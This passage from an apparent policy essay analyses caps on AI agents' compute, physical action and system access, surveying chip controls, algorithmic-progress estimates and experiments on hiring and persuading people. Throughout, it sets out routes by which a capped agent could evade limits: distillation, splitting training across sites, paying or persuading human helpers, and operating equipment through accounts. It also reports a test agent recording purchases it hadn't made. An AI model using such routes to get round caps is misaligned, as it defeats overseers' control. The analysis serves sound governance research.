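The other reading is that the controls still keep China's compute far below what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or about 9% of the world's stock. Xu said the leading American AI companies have more computing power than their Chinese rivals. He also expects that global supply won't catch up with demand until around 2029, and possibly later in China, according to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). Blablová and Rahman predicted in 2025 that China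 would stay at least one hardware generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. The shortages of 2026 are consistent with that, though Huawei's sales have grown faster than their article suggested.

Both readings can be true, because one concerns how fast China's own supply is growing and the other how much compute it has now. It is harder to tell how much the controls affected either. A 9% share would be strong evidence that the cap holds only if China would otherwise have bought much more, and its companies might have spent less than American ones anyway.

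Prices could help to settle this. If the controls are holding back a great deal of demand, the same chip should cost much more in China than elsewhere. A premium of 1.5 to 2 times on smuggled chips suggests a moderate shortage, although that price doesn't reflect demand from companies that won't risk buying them. The reported price of HBM suggests a much more severe shortage, but SK Hynix says that demand exceeds supply worldwide, so part of the price increase would have happened without the controls. It would be more useful to compare prices inside and outside China in the same month, but nobody has published a reliable series.

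To test whether the controls sped up Chinese industry, researchers would need to look for a change in its progress after 2022. The performance gap between the best Chinese and Western chips narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025, so it had begun to close before the controls. China's government had already named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan. Alfaro and colleagues compared industries more and less exposed to the rare earth shortage, and a similar comparison for chips would be a better test than Huawei's sales figures.

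The origin of the parts matters as much as the number of chips. The chokepoint is disappearing if Huawei's output keeps growing on SMIC processors and Chinese memory, but it has only moved to memory if that output depends on Korean supply. CXMT's memory yields over the next two years will be an early sign of which is happening, as long as someone outside the company can measure them.

The most direct test of whether Huawei's chips can replace American ones would be to let Chinese companies choose. CNAS found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable models made entirely in China by 2025. Xu expects many developers to train on the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's new training chip, from 2027. If Chinese companies still buy most of the 880,000 approved American chips once they are free to, Huawei's chips are not yet a good substitute. China's own import restrictions make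 this hard to observe, because a company that buys Ascend chips today may prefer them or may have no alternative.

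## Advanced chips: doing the same work with fewer

Smuggling, renting and domestic production all give a capped buyer more chips. A cap on compute can also weaken without more chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. In the formula for a capped agent, these improvements raise B, the work each unit of compute does, which has the same effect as a larger allowance. An agent can also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer, or spread its training over several sites that are each small enough to escape the cap.

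### How fast the need for compute falls

Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same capability. But much of it probably comes from better training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The best-known early estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given prediction error falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, each measuring how well a model predicted the words in a standard collection of text. Prediction error falls as a model gets larger and trains on more text. They assumed that each unit of size and each unit of text counted for more every year, and found the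 yearly rates that best fitted the results. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times amount of text, so they could combine the two rates to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given error was falling. It halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

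Later estimates are mostly higher and much further apart.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, without those trained on a larger model's output | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Scher, 2025 | The cheapest model to reach each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

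For the estimate of 6×, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale. They then assumed that

C = k·ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But this k comes from only 12 models. The Llama 3.1 family on its own implies about 20× a year and the two older families 4× or 5×, and nobody has explained the difference.

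Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute. The compute needed fell 16× a year at the median and 57× a year in a weighted average, which the title rounds up. Estimates for single levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000×. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A commenter on the post suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Excluding them lowered the weighted average to 44× and left the median at 16×.

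The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly others can match an existing level of capability with less compute. This is easier than making the most capable models more efficient, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability and used about 3% as much training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models as far as they could identify them. An agent that can query a stronger model could use distillation to get around a cap, but an agent without that access would see slower progress than Scher's figures suggest. Newer models may also have had more practice on the benchmarks, and many use more compute on each answer, which isn't counted in training compute.

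The gains also seem to depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses small experiments to compare the transformer with the LSTM, the design that came before it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a gain of 352× for the switch to early transformers. Most of the other changes tested gave a constant gain of less than 2× each. Altogether, the changes could account for progress of 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the extrapolation runs to 10^22, so a small error in the trend would change the total a great deal.

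If these estimates are right, a very tight cap weakens more slowly than the usual estimates imply. For models trained with 10^16 operations, the estimated progress over a decade is only about 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. But a single H100 can perform 10^16 operations in about ten seconds, so few practical caps would be that tight.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a dangerous task needs M times as much compute as the cap allows, and the need falls r-fold a year. After t years the need has shrunk by r^t, and the cap stops working when r^t = M. The margin therefore lasts

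t = ln M / ln r years.

| Margin M | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Tightening the cap tenfold makes the margin last 2.1 years longer if r is 3× a year, but less than seven months longer if r is 60×. Uncertainty about r therefore matters more than the exact level of the cap. Across Epoch AI's range for r, a hundredfold margin could last from more than six and a half years at 2× to 14 months at 50×.

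The formula treats the cap as a fixed number of operations. A cap on the number of chips is looser, because an agent can perform more operations by running the chips for longer. Eight H100s at full speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Scher uses, so eight H100s would need 15 years to match that training run. If the number of operations required fell 20-fold, the eight chips could do it in nine months. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so both times would be longer.

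### Whether a cap also slows the research

Algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers have to run experiments. If a cap on everyone's compute slowed their work, r would fall and the margin would last longer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by examining how much compute past discoveries had used.

He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some carried over from three earlier models. For each one, he added up the operations in all the training runs reported in the original paper, sometimes using figures from the researchers themselves. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips they used. The training runs in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, which together were less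 than a tenth as fast as one H100.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most were faster ways of computing the same result, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of fitting very large models into the memory of many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under different caps. A cap at the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. He thinks the count, if anything, overstates the effect of a cap, since researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier,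 or run their machines for longer.

Other limits of the study point the opposite way. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and early exploration. He also left out most later work to confirm that an idea holds up at a larger scale, and the earlier research each idea built on. The catalogue excludes methods that companies kept private and anything from post-training. DeepSeek's developers may also have been more likely to cite their own work, which accounts for 5 of the 17 innovations in their model.

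The figure for eight H100s is less well supported than the one for GPT-2, because Barnett could determine the hardware used for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Eleven innovations took more than 6 × 10^22 operations, and the hardware is unknown for nine of them. Many of the missing cases are therefore among those most likely to have needed more than eight chips.

The share of innovations that a cap would allow also depends heavily on the date. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year. Computing performance per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the growth. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took at least 1,600 times as many operations as the transformer paper. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take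 about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress. That cap would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

Barnett's trend is hard to interpret, because researchers may use more compute simply because they have it. But they might also need it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers under a cap might never notice it. Whitfill and Wu similarly suggest that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they inform. Barnett's half probably includes some ideas that researchers could have had under a cap without learning their value.

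None of this helps much if the cap applies to a single agent. The rest of the world continues its research without the cap and publishes many of the results, which the agent can read. The compute the agent needs for the same work then falls roughly as fast as it does for everyone else, except for gains that appear only at large scale.

### Running a model for longer

Running a trained model, known as inference, uses compute as well as training. A model often does better on a task if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the step to early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as using ten times the training compute would have.

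*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a rule from earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson that performance stays the same if a developer halves the training compute and doubles the inference compute. Under this rule, an agent whose model had a hundredth of the necessary training compute could make up the difference by using a hundred times as much inference compute on each task. The rule must fail at some point, because a model too weak to recognise a good answer gains little from producing more answers.

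How much this weakens a cap depends on how many tasks the agent has to do. A hundredfold increase in cost would ruin a company that answers millions of questions a day, but it may be trivial for a single harmful act. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and a hundred times that is only $2,400. Inference is therefore a poor substitute for training in work that requires volume, but a good one where a single success is enough.

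A cap on all of an agent's compute would cover both training and inference, although the agent could still shift its allowance towards whichever helped it most. Many existing rules count only training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that this threshold places no limit on inference. In Ansari's example, a capability needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. Developers can also stay below a training threshold by adapting a smaller existing model or reusing parts of one.

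Capping inference is much harder than capping training. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. An enforcer would have to find clusters that small wherever they were. Barnett acknowledges, however, that making a safe model dangerous may take so much inference that only big, already monitored clusters could supply it.

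### Spreading training across sites

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in the same building, which makes a large training run easy to find. If developers could train well over slow connections, they could divide the run among many small clusters. The training would still take at least as many operations, so splitting it up wouldn't reduce an agent's need for compute. But it would defeat a cap whose enforcer counts the chips in each building and can't tell that the same agent controls several buildings.

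Researchers already have training methods that need much less communication. Barnett's 2025 paper cites one of them, DiLoCo, and a model trained this way, INTELLECT-1. Barnett warns that progress in this area could seriously undermine rules aimed at large training runs. The innovations in his catalogue that spread training over many chips are also among those that took the most hardware to develop, and one took the equivalent of about 480 H100s. These innovations were designed for chips in the same cluster, but if methods for distant sites need as much hardware to develop, a cap that covered everyone might delay them more than other kinds of progress.

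Dividing the work also makes it harder to recognise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but was less accurate when the training ran across several providers. A customer that one provider turns away can also split its order among others, in other countries if necessary. To address this, the American rule on rented chips adds together data centres that share work, but someone has to notice that they are sharing it.

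### Wider access and a higher frontier

Efficiency gains help anyone who can use them, including those with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects. Through the access effect, more people can reach a given capability as it gets cheaper. Through the performance effect, everyone can do more with the compute they have, so those with the most can reach capabilities nobody had before.

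Suppose a capped agent can train with 10^22 operations and a large laboratory with 10^25, and the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold a year. In three years the agent can match what the laboratory can do today. By then, the laboratory can do what would take 10^28 operations with today's methods, so it is still ahead by a factor of a thousand.

If a cap is meant to keep an agent below an absolute level of danger, only the access effect matters. If the laboratory can reach that level today, the cap fails in three years, however far ahead the laboratory has moved by then. The performance effect may still help indirectly, because the laboratory meets the danger first and others have those three years to prepare defences. The relevant rate is the catch-up rate, since the agent is repeating what someone else has done. Scher's higher figures are therefore the prudent ones to use, unless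 the agent has no access to stronger models or published methods.

The effect is different for a cap meant to preserve a relative advantage. The American chip controls partly have this purpose, as would a cap that kept a company's agents weaker than the systems monitoring them. In the example, the thousandfold ratio never changes. Under Ho, Denain and colleagues' equation, it gives the laboratory a lead of 0.168 × ln 1000, or 1.16 points on their scale, for as long as the ratio lasts. That is slightly more than GPT-5's 1.05-point lead over the original GPT-4. If some gains grow with scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, the laboratory's lead would widen.

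*Meek Models* comes to the opposite conclusion about relative advantage. Gundlach and colleagues measure a model by its error in predicting text, and use an established rule for how the error L falls as compute C grows:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows 3.57× a year. Both benefit from hardware that gets 1.4× cheaper and algorithms that get 2.8× better each year. The gap between their models' errors widens for about 3.3 years, then shrinks towards zero as both errors approach 1.7. No amount of compute can push the error below that floor, because human text is never fully predictable.

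Their poorer developer has a fixed budget in dollars, so it still benefits from cheaper chips, but a cap on operations would remove that benefit. With the other numbers unchanged, the gap would then peak after about 3.8 years, at a third of the capped model's initial distance from the floor. After ten years it would still be nearly a fifth of that distance. Under these assumptions, a relative cap also gradually loses its effect, but over decades.

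The gap in prediction error may not be the right one to watch, because small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps in a row about 60% of the time, while one at 95% succeeds about 8% of the time. *Meek Models* includes a version of this calculation, in which the richer developer's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps increases. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure that their results apply to models that learn from their own output or by trial and error, since those models aren't bound by the limits of human text.

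The evidence they collected is mixed. On a test of academic knowledge, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 to process a million tokens (words or pieces of words) quickly closed the gap with the best models overall. But that comparison shows what a buyer can get by running models that others have trained. When they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough stand-in for fixed training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, and they called the data inconclusive.

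## Physical action in the world

Physical action includes the work that people do for an agent as well as the work of its own machines. The main reason to consider capping it instead of compute is that a method for training a model with fewer chips spreads as fast as people can copy a file, but they can't add workers, machines or materials that quickly.

### The case for this cap

An agent with enough servers can go from one copy of a program to a thousand within minutes. To add the physical labor of a thousand people, it needs a thousand people to agree to help, or a thousand machines that someone has built, shipped and plugged in. Thinking faster also doesn't shorten a four-hour drive. So when the outcome is physical, σ between planning and doing is low, as with the mail-order firm's packing.

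Many of the gravest harms also end in a physical step. For example, a weapon design can't injure anyone until someone builds the weapon. An enforcer who controlled that step wouldn't need to know what the agent had worked out beforehand.

An agent also needs physical work to keep running. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, makes this point against Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model leaves out the risk that the agent breaks down. Neyer worked on data-centre reliability at Google, and reports that getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably is extremely hard, while a person can do it on about 90 watts and then do something completely different. He concludes that an agent might take good care of the people around it, because it can't replace a broken processor by itself. In the comments, Richard Ngo replies that this is a good argument against an agent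 suddenly killing everyone, but a poor one against it gradually automating their work.

Ngo's reply also applies to the cap, which works only while an agent has no good way to turn its other resources into physical action. The agent could try to do that with knowledge, money or persuasion, or by getting hold of machines.

### Teaching unskilled hands

An AI agent can't do physical work with knowledge alone, but its knowledge might let an untrained person do a specialist's work. If so, an enforcer who capped the agent's access to trained technicians would achieve very little.

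In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that researchers use to carry genes.

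Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help with parts of the work, though. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the model users finished about six days sooner. More model users than internet-only users also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models did worst at DNA assembly, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

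After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues had planned it for success rates of 19% and 40%, and at the rates they observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

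This result is mildly encouraging for a cap on physical action, at least with mid-2025 models. It is weaker evidence about an agent that sets out to direct people. Participants had to work out what to ask, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture, whereas an agent could follow the work through a camera and correct each mistake as it happened. Models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025. However, the trial gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which an agent's recruits would have to find.

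The low success rate also protects less against a harm that needs one success than against a harm that needs many. If twenty novices each have an independent 5% chance, at least one will succeed about 64% of the time. Anyone who tried this would need laboratory space for all twenty, so equipment would limit them more than skill.

### Paying people

More directly, an agent can pay people to do physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post errands and arrange payment entirely through software. It advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, and its suggested errands include inspecting a shopfront and collecting a package.

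The number of profiles is a poor guide to how much work people do, because it only counts sign-ups. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through the site's software channels, though a person may have been behind some of them. The median payment was $25 per worker. The listings drew about 51,000 applications, with a median of 29 each. Only 37 were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no places filled.

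The picture was similar at the end of May. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 listings that offered a task. One site had 778 of them, and two rival sites had one between them. Of the 779, 48.5% asked for physical action, and requesters had already cancelled 404. Only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, under 20 display names. These labels are unreliable, since in February nearly every listing was labeled "human", including all those that came through software.

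According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work on the site for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. He then applied for errands. One agent offered $110 for delivering flowers, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. After two days he had earned nothing.

So far, the site has far more willing workers than finished jobs, so the evidence that agents are hiring people on any scale is weak. This is little reassurance to someone designing a cap, because the site lacks serious demand, and an agent that wanted a job done would supply that itself. The agent would still have to check the work. More than a third of the listings that YeckehZaare examined asked for a photograph as proof, and a photograph can be faked. This is one way an agent can get less physical action for its money, but at $25 an errand,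 it could pay for the same job several times and still find it cheap.

Longer jobs have had more success. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. At the median price on RentAHuman, $100,000 would pay for 4,000 errands.

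Luna's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). An agent can't sign an employment contract in its own name, so an enforcer can act against the company that signs for it. Small errands are harder to trace to a company. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or developer that connected them to the site, but a worker who sees only the task can't easily find out which one.

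Managing people is also difficult for current agents. Lichtenberg describes a test in which about 25 journalists sent requests to another Andon Labs agent at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the event. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, says its agents do best in the simplest businesses. An agent that can hire a hundred people may therefore get much less than a hundred people's work from them. This limit comes from the agent's lack of skill, which an enforcer doesn't control and shouldn't expect to last.

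### Persuading people

An agent with no money could ask people to help for free. The best evidence about how well this might work comes from fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared an AI model with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. About 2,900 participants in an online study each had a text conversation with the AI, a canvasser or, in a control group, a partner who didn't ask for anything. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

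In earlier experiments by the same group, AI models also changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did. Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as debaters who had practised against it. An enforcer could remove the AI's advantage by limiting how much it writes, but the agent would still be as persuasive as a champion debater. It could also talk to thousands of people at once unless the limit covered all its conversations together.

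Persuading someone to donate part of a bonus they have just received is very different from persuading them to run a stranger's errand. The participants had signed up for a paid study, and the canvassers had to work by text instead of face to face. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect. This fading matters less for an errand than for an opinion, because a helper only has to stay convinced until the job is done.

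The experiment is stronger evidence that an agent can use persuasion to get money, which it can then use to hire people. The lamp agent did something similar when it got its customers to pay in advance.

### Getting hold of machines

Factories worldwide had more than four million industrial robots in use by 2024 and were adding about half a million a year. Most repeat a few programmed movements at a fixed station. An agent that took control of one would gain little beyond the ability to do that robot's existing task, such as welding car doors.

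Laboratories that run experiments to order are more flexible. Customers send instructions over the internet, and machines do much of the handling. This could remove the difficulty that novices had with manual work in Hong and colleagues' study, and Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate may not apply once models are connected to tools that automate laboratory work. But the operator sees each order and can refuse it, so for an agent, using such a laboratory is closer to hiring a contractor than to owning a machine.

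Humanoid robots could in principle do most of what people do, but there are few of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) guessed that manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 a year, and put the price of the best at about $100,000. It compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Even if each robot could do a person's work around the clock, the robots made in a year at that rate would replace only about 50,000 full-time workers.

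The same paper argues that these numbers could rise very quickly. In the past, machines have needed people to run them, so a country that kept adding machines without adding workers would soon get little from the extra ones. If robots could do almost all skilled work, they could mine the materials, make the parts and assemble more robots and factories. Industry would then grow without needing more workers. In terms of a cap, this would be acquisition of physical capacity on an enormous scale.

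*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two calculations of how fast automated production could grow. In the first, a set of automated factories can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are always building more. The stock grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. The second starts from a robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. The robot can work about five times as many hours, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year and costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in less than six months. The price would also fall. If robots follow solar panels, whose price has dropped about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a hundred-thousandfold increase would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $2,500.

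The short payback depends on a robot doing as much in an hour as a person does. A robot that worked at a fifth of a person's pace would do $50,000 worth of work a year and, after running costs, take four years to earn back its price. Robots would then be a decent investment but would not bring explosive growth. The slower pace seems more realistic for a machine with a drunk person's dexterity. The paper expects a gradual start because people will have to build the first capable robots.

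The argument is also about whole economies, whereas a cap applies to one agent or a group of them. An agent would need its own factory to benefit from this kind of growth, and factories are hard to hide. Neyer suggests watching for a sealed data centre that machines maintain without human help, which would show that an agent no longer needed people. Donald Hobson, commenting on Neyer's post, described how an agent might avoid notice by posing as a chief executive who works remotely, setting up a small company that makes robots, and letting them multiply in an isolated place. That plan needs money and hired people at the beginning, so a cap on machines alone would catch it late.

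Robot software could weaken a cap on machines much sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies control and cost as the two main barriers to useful robots, and predicts that better algorithms will solve the control problem. Once a developer has good control software, every suitable robot in the world can run it, which raises B for all of them at once in the formula for a capped agent. If an enforcer capped an agent at ten robots on the assumption that each could only stack boxes, a software update might let them do wiring too.

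### What the cap would count

A cap on robots is easy to define and fairly easy to check, but an agent could still use human labour, and people are cheaper, more skilful and far more numerous than robots. The obvious remedy is to also count people who act for the agent. The table applies three ways of counting to five people or machines that might do an agent's physical work.

| Who does the work | Cap on machines | Cap on paid work | Cap on instructions |
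|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that the agent controls | Counts it | Misses it | Counts it |
| An employee whom the agent manages | Misses it | Counts it | Counts it |
| A stranger who takes a paid errand | Misses it | Counts it if the enforcer sees the payment | Counts it if the enforcer sees the listing |
| A volunteer whom the agent has persuaded | Misses it | Misses it | Counts it if the enforcer sees the conversation |
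| A reader who follows the agent's general advice | Misses it | Misses it | Counts it, though it is usually harmless |

Only the cap on instructions covers every row, but it covers far too much. Someone who fixes a dripping tap after asking an agent how has moved matter on the agent's advice, and so has a doctor who changes a prescription after the agent points out an error. A cap that counted these cases would either ban most of what people want from an agent or be too high to limit anything. A cap that left out advice would need a rule to separate advice from orders, and a persuasive agent could phrase almost any order as advice.

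Counting only the people whom an agent means to use for its own ends would require the enforcer to know those ends, and a resource cap is appealing because it doesn't require that. The enforcer also can't rely on workers to report an agent's requests, because a person who delivers a package may not know that an agent asked for it, and one who does know may see nothing wrong.

Physical action also has no natural unit, whereas compute can be counted in operations. A cap on working hours would count an hour of a courier's time the same as an hour of a surgeon's, and a cap on weight would count a tonne of sand as far more than a gram of poison.

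A more practical cap would cover particular things and places instead of physical action in general. A government could require laboratories and suppliers of dangerous materials to check every order, whether it came from an agent, its hired courier or a volunteer. These checks would cover many routes at once, and the enforcer would no longer have to decide who is acting for whom. However, somebody has to list the dangerous things in advance, and the agent may find a harmful use for something that isn't on the list. The checks also apply to everyone, so they limit people as well as agents.

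### Harms that need no hands

A cap on physical action does not prevent harms the agent can cause without moving anything or asking someone else to, such as leaking the lamp firm's customer database, emptying its bank account, deleting a company's files and backups, or defrauding thousands of people at once. An agent improving AI systems could use chips that people have already installed, and would need no further physical help while those chips kept working.

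Persuasion can also be the harm itself. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups who talked to human persuaders. The average shift in opinion fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. That would be a weak way to change a country's politics permanently, but an agent trying to swing a vote would only need the effect to last until polling day.

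In other cases, somebody else's equipment carries out the physical step. An agent that got into a water plant's control system could open valves there without owning a machine or hiring anyone. A cap on the agent's own robots and helpers wouldn't cover this, because it acts through an account.

### Which physical resources stay scarce

Ordinary labour is the least promising resource to cap, because hundreds of thousands of people have offered it on a single website at prices that almost any agent with a budget could pay.

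Skilled people are scarcer, but it is hard to predict which skills are difficult. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which people normally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI models succeeded. Far fewer than expected completed the DNA assembly and virus production. An enforcer who relied on experts to pick the hardest task as a chokepoint might have picked the wrong one. Skilled people can also be hired, and refusals protect only if every one of them refuses. Better models and robots will reduce this kind of scarcity, which will probably be the next to disappear.

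Specialised plants should stay hard to replace for longer than manual labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a high-tech factory or power station takes one to three years to build if permits cause no delay, and mentions a Tesla car factory in Shanghai that was built in ten months. Money can therefore shorten the wait, but only for kinds of plant that people already know how to build. The wait is much longer where running the plant depends on years of experience, as in rare-earth processing. Large plants are also few and easy to find, so a cap on access to them is easier to enforce than a cap on manual labour.

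Common materials are unlikely to limit an agent for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, around three times the deposits that geologists know of or expect to find. But it adds that the Earth's crust holds thousands of times more copper at lower concentrations, and that engineers would probably learn to use less. Such a shortage raises costs, and technology gradually relieves it. Fissile material, for which bomb designers have never found a substitute, will stay scarce for much longer.

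The least replaceable resource is harder to identify for dangerous biology. The raw materials are small and often have ordinary uses, and Hong and colleagues supplied them to their participants, so the trial did not test how hard they are to get. If obtaining them is the difficult part, checks by suppliers could keep working even after models become excellent teachers. If it is easy, the main obstacle is skill, which people can gain more easily as models become better teachers.

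## Privileged access to systems and accounts

An agent can get around a cap on physical action if it operates equipment, such as a water plant's valves, through an account. An enforcer could instead cap privileged access by deciding which systems an agent may enter and what it may do there.

### How access differs from chips and machines

A login works only because a system's owner has set the system to accept it, whereas a chip works for anyone who has it. The owner can create a thousand more logins with little effort, so access stays scarce only as long as owners refuse to grant it.

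Access is also easy to copy. An agent that obtains a password can give it to a thousand copies of itself, while the rightful user still has it and may not notice. Nobody can count copies of a password the way an inspector counts chips in a data centre, and it can be hard even to tell who is using an account. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 31% said their organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026), and 68% could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026).

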